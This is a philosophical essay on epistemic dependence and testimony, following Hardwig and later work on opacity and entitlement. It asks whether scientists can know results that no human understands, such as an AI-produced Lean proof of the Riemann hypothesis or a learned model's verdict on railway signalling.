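# Epistemic dependence in science and whether AI systems can be trusted experts

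## Why scientists must rely on results they cannot check

Epistemic dependence means believing something because of someone else's work, without having the evidence oneself or without being able to assess it. Patients depend on doctors in this way, and scientists depend on one another. A biologist who grows cells and runs a statistical test on the data has usually never seen the proof that the test is sound, and the statistician who devised the test could not have grown the cells. The American philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that this dependence is not irrational, and many philosophers who study how research teams work have accepted his argument or something close to it. AI systems now produce results that no human has worked through, which raises the question of whether his argument still holds when a machine replaces the colleague whose work one cannot check.

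Mathematicians faced this question in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on the distribution of the prime numbers. He had produced the proof with the company's model Claude. It runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, within a day several checking programs had accepted the proof and the communities had declared full confidence that it was correct. Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that no paper explaining the proof in ordinary language came with it.

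In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) consider the objection that science has always run on trust in other people's understanding, so relying on AI may be no different. They answer that when a scientist depends on a human expert, someone in the community still has the understanding, and others can question that person and hold them to account. If no human understands an AI result, there is no such person. They allow, though, that reliability alone may be enough for knowledge. Whether their answer succeeds depends on what a scientist relies on when trusting a colleague, and Hardwig's article remains the natural place to start.

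### Believing on someone else's evidence

Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believes without having evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat is a premature ventricular contraction. He uses "evidence" to mean anything that counts toward establishing the truth of a claim, including sound arguments as well as facts. He can imagine getting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short."

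For results he cannot check, a scientist mostly has testimony instead of evidence, meaning that a source tells him something is so and he is asked to believe it on the source's word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), this looks like a poor basis for belief because speakers can lie, make mistakes or express themselves badly, and hearers can seldom check. Even so, people accept directions from strangers, and the directions are usually right.

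Hardwig is concerned with a harder case, where the speaker is an expert. He defines an expert as someone who has carried out a sustained and systematic inquiry into the question. The definition does not require experts to be right, because if it did, we often could not identify them without already knowing the answers. But when a question can be settled only by long inquiry, an expert is less likely to be wrong than an outsider, and an expert's errors are likely to be smaller.

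Suppose person A has evidence for a proposition p and person B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. Hardwig says that B then has good reasons to believe p too, but that these reasons are odd. B has learned that A has done the necessary inquiry and knows what he is talking about, which in Hardwig's view is evidence about A and not evidence for p.

Hardwig gives two grounds for that. The first is that the case for p is no stronger after B learns of A's evidence than it was before. The second is that appeals to authority cannot go on for ever. B may rely on A, who relies on someone else, but for the whole chain to be sound "it must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence", because nobody can establish a truth by citing what other people believe about it. The second ground was a common assumption in the field. An earlier version of the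 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also says that every chain of testimonial knowledge ends with a speaker who knows the thing directly, for instance by perception. Hardwig gives it one sentence, and in 1985 he had no particular reason to ask whether the "someone" had to be a person.

Many readers will object that B's reasons are evidence for p. If a good cardiologist tells me my heart is sound, surely that counts in favour of its being sound. Hardwig gives two replies in a footnote. First, he imagines two experts in conflict, A with evidence for p and C with evidence against it. If B believes p only because A does, B's reasons do nothing to weaken C's case; only A's evidence can do that. Second, he says one could construct cases where B has good reason to think A has good reasons, yet there is no evidence for p anywhere. One such case would be if A were a respected researcher who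 had secretly invented the data.

The second reply is weaker than the first, because misleading evidence is still evidence, and a defrauded reader could fairly claim to have had some. But the first establishes less than Hardwig wants. Suppose B starts at even odds on p, and A answers nine out of ten questions of this sort correctly. When A says that p is true, B should become 90 per cent confident in it, and most people would call whatever justifies that shift evidence. If a thousand others then adopt p only because A said so, B should stay at 90 per cent, because they are just repeating A. A, who has the data, also learns nothing about p from B's agreement. So B's reasons are evidence for B, but they add nothing to the community's total evidence. Hardwig needs no more than this. He writes that B's reasons depend logically on A's, whether or not we call them "evidence", and most of the rest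 of his argument follows once a critic accepts that dependence.

### How far behind the expert one can be

B may fall short of A in four ways, each worse than the one before. B has not done the inquiry. B may lack the competence to do it, and may never be able to acquire that competence. B may be unable to judge whether A's evidence is good. B may not even understand the evidence, or how it supports p.

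Hardwig gives examples from his own case. He can follow a study of how mass media affect voters, but he does not know the methods of social science well enough to judge it. With relativity, he cannot even read the books and articles that support his belief, and after a "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus" he suspects that no amount of effort would change that. He also borrows an example from Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch of a layman let loose in a chemical laboratory. The layman would not know how to work the instruments and might well break them. If he did manage a measurement and it contradicted the textbook, he would be right to conclude that he had made a mistake.

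Hardwig holds that B can be rational in believing p even with all four handicaps at once. He argues by reductio. Any complex culture contains more knowledge relevant to a person's beliefs than that person could ever learn. If rational belief required having the evidence oneself, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, which is absurd. The argument establishes that some belief of this kind must be rational, but leaves open how good B's reasons for trusting A have to be. Hardwig also admits that identifying the real experts can be an "excruciating practical problem."

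### When thinking for oneself is the irrational choice

Hardwig argues that it is less rational for a layman to reject all experts than to rely on them. Given enough talent and time, the layman could perhaps free himself from any one expert, but if he tried to free himself from all of them, his beliefs would be crude, badly informed and untested, and so less rational than the ones he gave up. Hardwig calls the opposing view a romantic ideal. Kant made "think for oneself" one of his three maxims for avoiding error, and much later philosophy treats independent judgment as the core of rationality, which implies that a responsible layman who cannot check an expert ought to read up until he can.

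One way to check an expert is to ask another. A patient can ask the family doctor which of the local cardiologists is best. This only adds a step to the formula, because the patient (B) now relies on the family doctor's (C's) well-founded opinion that the cardiologist's (A's) reasons are good. The patient still depends on experts, but has spread the dependence more carefully. The patient can also argue with the cardiologist, and a layman's objection may turn out to be devastating. But only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is, so the layman may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still looks good to him.

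Hardwig allows one large exception to deference, which is that a layman may rationally reject an expert's word on the ground that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Logic textbooks usually list such personal attacks as fallacies. Such attacks matter little among specialists, who can test the argument itself, but a layman has only the expert to go on, so the expert's motives become proper evidence. Hardwig also concedes that when the best experts disagree, the layman should suspend judgment or admit that any choice between them has no rational basis, and that a layman who has done everything right may still end up with a false belief.

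### Ninety-nine authors and forty-seven events

Hardwig's more surprising claim is that scientists are in the same position as laymen, even inside their own fields. His main example is *Charm Photoproduction Cross Section at 20 GeV* (Abe, Bacon et al., 1983), a physics paper with 99 authors. At the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center in California, the team fired a beam of high-energy light into a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid hydrogen in which charged particles leave visible tracks. They were looking for charmed particles, which decay so soon after they form that the team needed a high-resolution camera to photograph the tracks.

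One of the 99, William Bugg of the University of Tennessee, told Hardwig what the work involved. The experiment was part of a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years. About 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The collaboration then split into five regional groups, which looked through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that showed charm. The West Coast group handled about a third of the data, which took its 40 physicists and technicians about 60 person-years. If the other groups worked at the same rate, the analysis took about 180 person-years and the whole experiment about 280, the equivalent of seven forty-year careers.

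Nobody could have done this alone, and Hardwig thinks it would be pointless to try. Bugg expected another group to find a considerably better technique within three years, so a lone physicist's result would have been obsolete long before it was ready. The authors as a group did not understand everything in their own paper either, and many of them would not have known how a given number in it was obtained. The few people closest to the data wrote a draft, and the team then met to argue over it. All 99 were experimentalists, who could not have made the changes to theory that their result might call for. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have designed and built the apparatus.

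The paper itself shows that the dependence goes further. It reports the charm cross section, a measure of how often the light produces charm when it strikes a proton. (Hardwig describes it as a measurement of how long charmed particles live, but those lifetimes had appeared in an earlier article.) Of the 47 events, 37 survived the final selection, and from those the team calculated a cross section of 63 nanobarns, with an uncertainty of about half that. They had to correct for the charm events their selection had thrown out, and the correction depends heavily on how often charmed particles decay in each possible way. They took those proportions from another physicist's article. They also had to know how many events the film scanners had missed, so they had the film scanned twice and estimated that the scanners had found about 95 per cent. Abe and colleagues close by thanking the scanners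 for finding the events.

Hardwig grants that this is an extreme case, but it is not extreme for its field. Of the 42 articles on elementary particles that *Physical Review Letters* published over three months of 1983, only five had a single author. He finds the same dependence on others in ordinary scholarship. Most footnotes are appeals to authority, and an author who uses one to supply a premise relies on that authority as a layman would. Scientists do not repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something about it seems suspicious. The exposure of a fraud therefore horrifies them, because it reminds them how much of their own work rests on work they never verified.

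### Who knows the result

To isolate the logic, Hardwig reduces such a project to five people, A to E, and a few propositions. He leaves the letters abstract, so the last column of the table gives rough examples from the charm experiment.

| Person | Contributes | Takes from others | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | m | nothing | Film scanner who finds the charm events |
| B | n | nothing | Physicist who measures how much light entered the chamber |
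| C | if m, then o | m, from A | Physicist who works out how many events really occurred, given the number found |
| D | if n and o, then p | n, from B; o, from C | Physicist who combines the two into a cross section |
| E | nothing | p, from D | Theorist who tests a model against the published figure |

Suppose this is the only way to find out that p. D concludes that p without having looked at the film or measured the beam, and may never have heard of A. E has only D's word for it. If no one in the chain has all the evidence, does anybody know that p?

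Hardwig observes that a "courageous enough epistemologist" might hold that cooperative research never yields knowledge, but he does not find this option attractive. If such research can yield knowledge, two possibilities remain.

On one view, D and E know that p vicariously, through other people's knowing it, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding p. This lets us keep saying, as we ordinarily do, that a physicist knows the cross section of charm production. But it also seems to count some strange cases as knowledge. Hardwig imagines an eminent physicist telling him that a quark is a fundamental particle. He checks the physicist's credentials and finds them unsurpassed, but he has no idea what a quark is. On the vicarious view, it is hard to say why he would not know that quarks are fundamental, even though he does not understand the claim.

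The alternative is that the community of A, B, C, D and E knows that p but no single member does, so D may say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig thinks this view may be easier to accept because it keeps the old idea that a knower must understand the claim and have the evidence for it, though it gives up the idea that knowers are always individuals. He traces a version of the view to Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that the community of inquirers is the primary knower. Hardwig does not choose between the two alternatives.

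The choice matters once a machine is part of the chain. If people can know things vicariously, a mathematician might know that the Riemann hypothesis is true with only good reason to think that something further along the chain has the evidence. Community knowledge also requires that the understanding be somewhere in the community. If no human member has it, then either the community does not yet know the theorem in this sense or the machine is one of its members.

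Critics have tried to escape the dilemma. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, report that Jonathan Adler, Elizabeth Fricker and Alvin Goldman all deny that a layman's trust must be blind, because laymen usually have indirect evidence about their informants. Miller, in *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community*, replies that this misses the point, because having some evidence does not mean having enough for knowledge.

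Miller's example is the eclipse expedition of 1919, which Arthur Eddington announced as a confirmation of Einstein's theory of gravity. Some historians hold that Eddington threw out eighteen photographic plates from Brazil for no good scientific reason, and that with them the results would have favoured Newton. Miller imagines a newspaper reader, Hyde, who sees the headline the next morning and comes to believe Einstein's theory. Hyde's double, Jekyll, reads the same headline and forms the same true belief in a world just like ours, except that there the team did the experiment properly. Miller says that Jekyll knows and Hyde does not. Since everything in the two readers' heads is the same, the difference must come from the evidence Eddington's team had.

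Other historians defend the decision to drop the plates, but the argument doesn't depend on this case, since any careless experiment with a lucky result would serve. A stronger objection would be that Jekyll doesn't know, because a reader who would have believed the headline anyway lacks knowledge in both worlds. Miller answers that scientists cut corners often enough for Jekyll's position to be common, so anyone who denies him knowledge must also deny it to many people who rely on sound science. That conclusion is hard to accept, and it brings the critic close to the courageous epistemologist whom Hardwig had already declined to join.

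### Honesty and care

In 1985 Hardwig said little about what B's good reasons concerning A would consist of, though he closed by remarking that rationality itself rests on trust. He returned to the subject in "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991). According to Rolin's survey of the later debate, *Trust in Science* (2020), that article requires A to be competent in the field, as before. A must also be conscientious, able to judge how far A's own knowledge reaches, and honest about both believing p and having good reasons for it. Hardwig holds that even competence is not purely intellectual, since mastering a subject and keeping up with it takes self-discipline and persistence.

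On the 1991 account, B's belief is therefore only as reliable as A's character, whereas in the earlier article it could seem enough that A had carried out the inquiry. A chain is unreliable if it ends with a brilliant experimenter who shades the truth or a truthful one who is careless with the data.

Hardwig considers whether B could trust A without knowing A's character, simply because science catches and punishes cheats and so gives A strong incentives to tell the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leans towards this view, arguing that reputation, replication and peer review make serious misconduct unusual in science, though the overview it quotes in support concedes that no reliable figures exist. Hardwig thinks incentives help but are not enough. "There are no 'people-proof' institutions," he writes. Karen Frost-Arnold later described some of the limits of these incentives,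 in work that Rolin summarises. Reviewers judge whether a paper is original and well argued, but do not check each stage of the research behind it. When fraud is discovered, a university or journal can often impose penalties only within its own organisation. Junior scientists, who have the least power to retaliate, therefore look for signs of good character before agreeing to collaborate.

Field studies suggest that scientists seldom depend on one another as completely as in Hardwig's formula. The philosopher Susann Wagenknecht observed research groups and found that trust in a colleague was rarely a scientist's only reason for accepting a result. The scientists questioned one another, judged how well the answers held up, and compared what they heard with what they already knew. Most ended up with a partial grasp of the evidence and some confidence in the colleague, in varying proportions.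 Philosophers still disagree about whether that confidence has to amount to trust in the moral sense. Machery (2025) argues in *Science Without Trust*, against a broad consensus, that reliance alone is enough.

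## What it means that no human understands a result

The scientists Wagenknecht observed usually had at least a partial grasp of the evidence behind a colleague's result. When people say that no human understands a machine's result, they mean that nobody has even that partial grasp. They may mean that nobody can follow the computation, that nobody has worked through the proof, or that nobody knows what the result means. These cases differ in what a person can still check and whom they can ask.

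### Opaque to one person, to all humans, or to anyone

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the usual definition of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly everything that bears on whether its results are right. It is essentially opaque to the person if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all of these elements.

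The proof behind a statistical test is opaque to a biologist who has never read it, but she could study it. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, calls this accidental opacity because learning can remove it. A large computer simulation is too fast and too complex for any human or group of humans to follow each step, however much they learn.

In principle, a person with enough paper and patience could do the same sums, and the first versions of Thomas Schelling's simulations of segregation were done by hand. Humphreys answers that science has to go by what is possible in practice, since a weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for forecasting.

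The word "all" in the definition raises another problem. Koskinen says that when an instrument is only accidentally opaque, someone in the research group or the wider community knows everything relevant about how it works. Boge, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, doubts this even for ordinary measuring instruments, because manufacturers only partly understand how their own products work and rely on rules of thumb for the rest. If every detail counted as relevant, most laboratory equipment would be opaque to everybody. Boge and Grünke (2019), in *Computer simulations, Machine Learning and the Laplacean Demon*, use a narrower test, under which information is relevant only if it helps to justify accepting the output or gives insight into how the process gets from input to output.

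Boge and Grünke add a third grade. A process is fundamentally opaque if no agent of any kind could know everything relevant about it. They test this with Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence like ours but vastly more powerful. The demon could read the millions of lines of code that simulate particle collisions for the ATLAS experiment at CERN, so the code is opaque only to beings like us.

The same goes for the training of a learned model, a system whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from rules a designer wrote. One network that physicists trained to look for a new kind of Higgs boson had five inner layers of 300 units each, with about a trillion paths from the first of these layers to the last. No human could trace them all, but the demon could, and it could also recompute every training step.

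In their formal version, Boge and Grünke replace "cannot know" with "does not know at any time". This makes the definition too broad, since a three-line proof that someone never reads would be essentially opaque to that person. Humphreys's "impossible" is the better wording. Under either wording, a result that no human can understand need not be fundamentally opaque, because some other kind of agent might understand it.

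### Depending on a colleague's work

Wagenknecht (2014), in *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice*, draws a related distinction between ways of depending on a colleague. A scientist's dependence is translucent if she has the expertise to do the colleague's part of the work herself and to assess it thoroughly, and opaque if she lacks that expertise. Hardwig's B depends translucently on A if B could have done the inquiry but has not, and opaquely if B could neither do it nor judge it.

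Wagenknecht stresses that many cases fall in between. One reason is that doing the work and assessing it take different skills, so a theorist may be able to judge an experiment she could not run.

Dependence can be opaque without the work being essentially opaque. The charm paper had 99 authors, many of whom could not have checked one another's contributions, but for each contribution there was somebody who could. Koskinen points out that this changes with an essentially opaque AI system. The scientist who uses it lacks the expertise to check its work, just as she might lack the expertise to check a colleague's, but no engineer behind the system has that expertise either.

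### Three situations

"No human understands it" can describe any of the following:

- **(a)** People understand the claim but not how the machine reached it.
- **(b)** People understand the claim and have its full justification in writing, but nobody has grasped the justification.
- **(c)** The claim uses concepts that no human grasps.

Suppose a railway has 80 signals, each showing red or green. An engineer wants to know whether the signalling rules could ever let two trains onto the same stretch of track. The signals have about 10²⁴ possible settings, far too many to check one by one, so she gives the rules to an AI system.

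In situation (a), the system is a learned model trained on thousands of railways that engineers had already analysed, and its output is the word "safe". The engineer knows exactly what this means. She can look up the model's record, and if 990 of the last 1,000 railways it labelled safe were safe, she can be about 99 per cent confident that hers is too, provided it is like those. This condition matters because learned models can fail in ways that an ordinary record would not reveal. Koskinen describes a small printed patch that made image classifiers label a scene as a toaster, whatever else was in the picture.

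She can also look for a sequence of signals that brings two trains together. Finding one would refute the verdict, but no number of failed searches would prove it. The model's designers can tell her how they trained it but not why it labelled this railway safe. Other engineers can still help, because the claim is about trains and they can analyse the rules without the model. Biologists are in a better position to check a predicted protein shape, because they can determine the shape by experiment and compare the two.

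In situation (b), the system produces a proof that the rules never let two trains meet. The proof is 17 million lines long, the same length as the Riemann proof. It has been accepted by a proof checker, a small program that confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. The engineer can examine any line. She should also examine the statement that the proof establishes, because if the formal definition of a train assumes that it fits on one stretch of track, the theorem does not cover long freight trains.

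A logician can tell her whether the checker is sound, and a colleague can help her with a particular step. But nobody can tell her why these rules keep the trains apart, or whether they still would if one more signal were added. In Boge and Grünke's terms, she has the information that justifies the result but not the information that would give insight into it.

The fact that nobody has understood the proof does not show that it is essentially opaque, meaning that nobody could understand it. Someone who read a line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would finish in about 24 years, and 24 people could divide the reading and finish in one. They might confirm millions of steps without learning why the theorem holds, or they might find a short argument within the long one, but we cannot tell which until somebody tries.

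In situation (c), the system's output is "The network is torvic." The system sorts thousands of railways into torvic and not torvic, and its answers stay the same when somebody renames the stations. When asked for a definition, it produces other words that nobody understands. Engineers who have studied hundreds of examples still cannot classify a new one better than chance. The engineer can check that the system uses the word consistently, but no human can tell her what it means, and she can say what she believes only by repeating the sentence.

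Suppose the output also includes "No torvic network ever lets two trains onto the same stretch of track." The engineer understands what this implies for her railway. She can test that consequence as in (a) or, if it comes with a proof, check the proof as in (b). She can rely on the result to run her trains without learning what "torvic" means.

The border between (b) and (c) is not sharp. If "torvic" had a definition a million lines long, with every line in familiar terms, its meaning would be written down but nobody would have understood it. The clearest case of (c) would be a concept with no definition in human terms.

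### Believing a sentence, or believing that it is true

The layman in Hardwig's quark example is in something like situation (c). Hardwig asked whether the layman could know that quarks are fundamental particles, but one can also ask whether the layman even believes it.

A layman can use the word "quark" meaningfully because he uses it to mean whatever physicists mean by it. According to Recanati's *Deferential Concepts*, this works only if the person he defers to has mastered the concept or defers, directly or through others, to someone who has. Hardwig similarly requires that a chain of authority end with someone who has the evidence. But a claim for which nobody has the evidence is still meaningful, whereas if nobody has mastered the concept, there may be no claim to support.

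The chain of deference for "quark" ends with a physicist, but for "torvic" it ends with the machine or does not end at all. If a machine can master a concept, "The network is torvic" has a definite meaning, and the engineer can defer to the machine about it. If a machine cannot, its consistent use of the word may show only that it is responding to some regularity, and the sentence may be neither true nor false.

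Suppose the sentence does mean something. Sperber (1997), in *Intuitive and reflective beliefs*, describes an attitude the engineer could have to it. He imagines a girl, Lisa, who has only used "Sun" as the name of one object, and who hears her science teacher say that there are millions of suns in the universe. Lisa trusts the teacher, so she comes to believe that there are millions of "suns", whatever the teacher means by that. A boy, Bob, learns at Sunday school that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one. He knows every word and accepts that the sentence must be true, "whatever this means."

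Sperber argues that people have two kinds of belief. They can use intuitive beliefs freely as premises in their thoughts and actions. They hold reflective beliefs together with a reason for accepting them, such as "the teacher, who is reliable, said that...". People can therefore hold beliefs containing concepts that they can think about but cannot reason with. Sperber says that, by everyday standards, the students in his examples do believe what their teachers told them. Moya and Grimaltos (2013) apply a stricter standard in *Proper Beliefs and Quasi-Beliefs*, holding that someone can consider a proposition true without properly believing it.

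The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "believe", but it helps to ask what a person could infer. Lisa can conclude that the universe contains many things like the Sun. From "The network is torvic" alone, the engineer can conclude that at least one network is torvic, and very little else. She can't tell whether the sentence gives her a reason to slow the trains down, or what observation would count against it. It seems right to say that she believes the sentence is true but has no corresponding belief about the railway. She gets one only when somebody explains a consequence of the sentence in terms she understands.

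Lisa will learn what a sun is, and Hardwig's layman could ask a physicist to explain quarks, but no human can teach the engineer what "torvic" means. Still, people may eventually understand a concept that nobody grasps today, and engineers might learn "torvic" after years of working with the system. Humphreys remarks in a footnote that how far humans could understand non-human categories is one version of a challenge that computational science already faces.

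### Which of these exist in 2026

Situation (a) is common. Boge reports that the AlphaFold2 model has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, compared with roughly 300,000 known from experiments. The Riemann proof has been an example of (b) since November 2026 and will remain one until somebody understands it.

Situation (c) is still hypothetical. The nearest evidence comes from particle physics, where *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, by Boge and de Regt, reports some signs that neural networks can acquire complex physical concepts on their own. In a 2018 experiment described by Boge and Grünke, the physicists Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek trained networks on simulated collisions to tell the traces of a hypothetical new particle from ordinary background. They then removed information from the data, one quantity at a time. In one version,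 removing the mass of the decay products reduced the network to guessing. In another, the network still did somewhat better than chance until they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which the products flew apart. The networks had apparently been using both quantities.

Physicists already had these two concepts, and knew to test for them because they had designed the simulated particle themselves. With real data and an unknown particle, a network might still beat chance after physicists had removed every quantity they could think of. Boge and Grünke suspect that what the network had picked up about the world could then be fundamentally opaque, though they call this speculation. Its success might come from an alien concept, or from an ordinary quantity that nobody had thought to remove. Even if the concept were alien, the result would belong to (a), because physicists would understand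 the network's output, which is that a collision does or does not show signs of a new particle.

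## Whether a chain of trust must end in a person who has the evidence

Hardwig held that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. Nobody has worked through the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a mathematician who accepts the theorem seems to rely on a chain with no such end. The case against accepting it, and other results like it, runs as follows:

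1. An appeal to authority passes on reasons for belief and creates none.
2. So a sound chain of appeals must end with someone who possesses the evidence.
3. For some machine results, no human possesses the evidence.
4. A machine cannot possess evidence.
5. So a belief that rests on one of these results has no support.

The conclusion follows from premises 2, 3 and 4, and premise 1 is the reason for premise 2. The conclusion is about the belief, not the believer's good sense. A reader deceived by a fraudulent researcher may be reasonable, but the reader's belief is still unsupported.

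### Passing on reasons without creating any

Premise 1 treats testimony like memory. If someone proved a theorem last year and remembers today that it is true, the memory keeps whatever support the proof gave and adds none. Malmgren (2006) attributes this comparison to the American philosopher Tyler Burge. On Burge's view, if all goes well, a hearer gets the same kind of warrant the speaker had, where "warrant" means whatever makes a belief a good one to hold.

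A hearer can still end up with better support than any of the speakers. Suppose two geologists independently study whether a hill contains copper, and each finds evidence that is four times as likely if there is copper as if there isn't. Starting from even odds, each should be 80 per cent confident that there is. A mine owner who has examined no rocks but hears from both geologists should multiply the two ratios, which gives odds of 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. This is consistent with the premise, because the extra confidence comes from combining evidence the geologists already had between them.

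Jennifer Lackey's example is harder for the view that a chain of trust must end in a person who has the evidence. She imagines a schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately from good sources. The pupils come to know something that their teacher does not believe. The best reply is that the pupils' reasons still come from biologists, who have the evidence. If that is right, a link in the middle of a chain need not have any beliefs, and a machine that only relays human findings poses no problem, but a machine at the end of the chain does.

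### Having the proof on file

Mathematicians have the whole Riemann proof in writing, but this doesn't make premise 3 false, because having the text is different from having the evidence in it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, Burge holds that evidence supports a belief only if a subject possesses or appreciates it. Nobody has yet appreciated this proof as a whole.

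Mathematicians do have other evidence, since they know that several checking programs accepted the proof. A railway engineer may likewise know that a model's verdicts on signalling have nearly always been right. Hardwig would call both evidence about a source. A defender of premise 3 must therefore take "the evidence" to mean the grounds that settle the question itself, such as the steps of the proof. On that reading, the premise is true of the Riemann proof, at least for now, and of many verdicts by learned models.

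### Whether a machine can hold evidence

Suppose an AI system examines a railway's signalling rules and reports that two trains can never meet at a certain junction. When an engineer asks why, it cites two rules that stop both approach signals from showing green at the same time. She points out that one of the rules doesn't apply at night, and the system withdraws its claim and looks for another argument. If a human analyst had done this, we would readily say he had evidence. So it seems that a system that processes data and gives reasons has evidence in every sense that matters, and that premise 4 is false.

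Whether this objection succeeds depends on what counts as evidence and what it takes to have it. It succeeds most easily on Hardwig's own broad definition, which counts sound arguments as evidence. If having evidence means being able to use it to reach, defend and revise a conclusion, the railway system has it. Burge's mature view also requires little reflection. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks some animals probably have reasons for their perceptual beliefs, although they cannot understand those reasons or call them to mind. On this view, a machine would not need to reflect on its reasons either, but it would still need beliefs for them to support.

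On other accounts, having evidence requires belief. Timothy Williamson identifies a person's evidence with what the person knows, and on the usual view, knowing something requires believing it. If a belief is just a state that guides inference and action in the right way, the railway system may have beliefs and therefore evidence. If belief requires something more, such as a conscious mind, the objection fails.

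Some philosophers tie evidence to consciousness. *Explaining Perceptual Entitlement* finds an advantage in views on which consciousness helps to support perceptual belief. On such a view, how a wall looks to someone supports their belief that it is red, and nothing looks any way to a machine without experience. This is plausible for colours but less so for proofs. A mathematician's evidence for a theorem is a piece of reasoning, and she still has it while she is asleep. One could answer that she can consciously recall the reasoning when she wakes, which an unconscious machine never can. But it is hard to see why that should matter, because whether the steps follow from one another does not depend on what it is like to think about them.

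Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, deny on other grounds that a machine's output alone can be a reason to believe anything. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something means taking responsibility for defending it. Nobody can hold a machine responsible, they argue, so a machine cannot assert anything, and its outputs justify belief only when people accept responsibility for them. This argument bears more directly on who can testify than on who has evidence. A witness who refuses to speak still has the evidence of what she saw, and a company that has never read a proof does not acquire the evidence in it by vouching for it.

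The railway system is an easier case than many real machines. A learned model that prints only the word "safe" may be unable to cite any of the railways it was trained on. It is then like a person who remembers that a mushroom is poisonous but has forgotten how she found out. A system that prints reasons may have reached its answer some other way. This doesn't matter for a formal proof, because the steps support the theorem however the system found them. In other cases, the printed reasons are the system's own evidence only if they helped produce the answer.

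### Burge's right to accept what a rational source presents

Even if a machine cannot hold evidence, a critic can deny premise 2, that a sound chain must end with someone who holds it. This reply usually starts from Burge's work, especially "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), which extends his account of testimony to computers.

He argues that a hearer needs no evidence that a source is reliable before believing it. The hearer has an entitlement, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* describes as a warrant that the believer need not understand or be able to recognise. Philosophers introduced the idea partly to explain how young children and animals can know things about the world that they cannot justify.

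Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs where the entitlement comes from. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because only a being that forms beliefs and intentions for reasons can produce one. A rational source is a sign of truth, because rational beings have capacities, such as perception and memory, that usually give them true beliefs. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth, and a hearer may accept it unless there are stronger reasons not to. This argument doesn't require the source to be human. In Graham's words, it could be "a human, a Martian or an intelligent blob".

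But a rational being may have good reason to lie. Burge answers that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. On his view, someone who profits by lying falls short of full rationality in one respect, and hearers may presume that a speaker is rational in this respect unless something suggests a special motive. Graham objects that a thing can have a function without performing it reliably. Rabbits' mechanism for detecting danger, for example, may keep them alive even if most of its alarms are false. So even if presenting the truth is a function of reason, it does not follow that rational speakers usually tell the truth.

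Burge's main example of a computer at work is the proof of the four colour theorem, which *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (Duede and Davey, 2024) describes in detail. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them all, which took more than a month. Two years later, Thomas Tymoczko argued that belief in the theorem now rested on a premise about equipment, namely that carefully written programs reliably give true results. If so, people knew the theorem from a kind of experiment.

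Burge disagreed, and Duede and Davey explain his reasoning by comparing the computer with memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof may remember that she has already established a lemma, a smaller result that she needs, and reason from it. She does not add "my memory is reliable" as a premise. If she had to, every long proof would rest partly on psychology. Burge counts memory, unlike a thermometer, as a resource for reason, and holds that such resources "are, other things equal, to be believed". Appel and Haken's program was another such resource because it did their reasoning for them in a way they understood.

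A person loses the entitlement when there is good reason to doubt the source. Appel and Haken would have lost theirs if they had learned that the computer was malfunctioning, but they did not first have to prove that it was working. A hearer would likewise lose theirs if there were evidence that the speaker was lying or knew nothing about the subject.

Duede and Davey argue that Burge's treatment of computers does not cover language models, although his general principle might seem to, since the models write intelligible sentences. Appel and Haken could say what their program was doing at every stage, but nobody can do this for a trained model. A model is more like the mathematical genius Burge discusses, whose explanations nobody can follow. People may have inductive grounds for believing the genius if past answers have been right, but they do not have the entitlement. Duede and Davey think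 people can recover the entitlement by running a proof checker they understand, even on a proof too long for anyone to read.

Another, more ordinary obstacle is that most people who use language models know the models can produce fluent falsehoods. That knowledge is a reason for doubt, and once it has defeated the entitlement, users need the very evidence that the entitlement was supposed to make unnecessary, namely positive evidence that the model is reliable on their question.

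*The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy and Appeals to Expert Testimony* (2006) raises the related objection that Burge's view cannot adequately separate legitimate appeals to authority from fallacious ones. An actor in a white coat and a cardiologist can both make intelligible statements about the heart. Burge could answer that a hearer who knows the actor has no training has a reason to doubt him. But then the hearer is using what he knows about the two speakers to decide which one to trust, much as in Hardwig's account.

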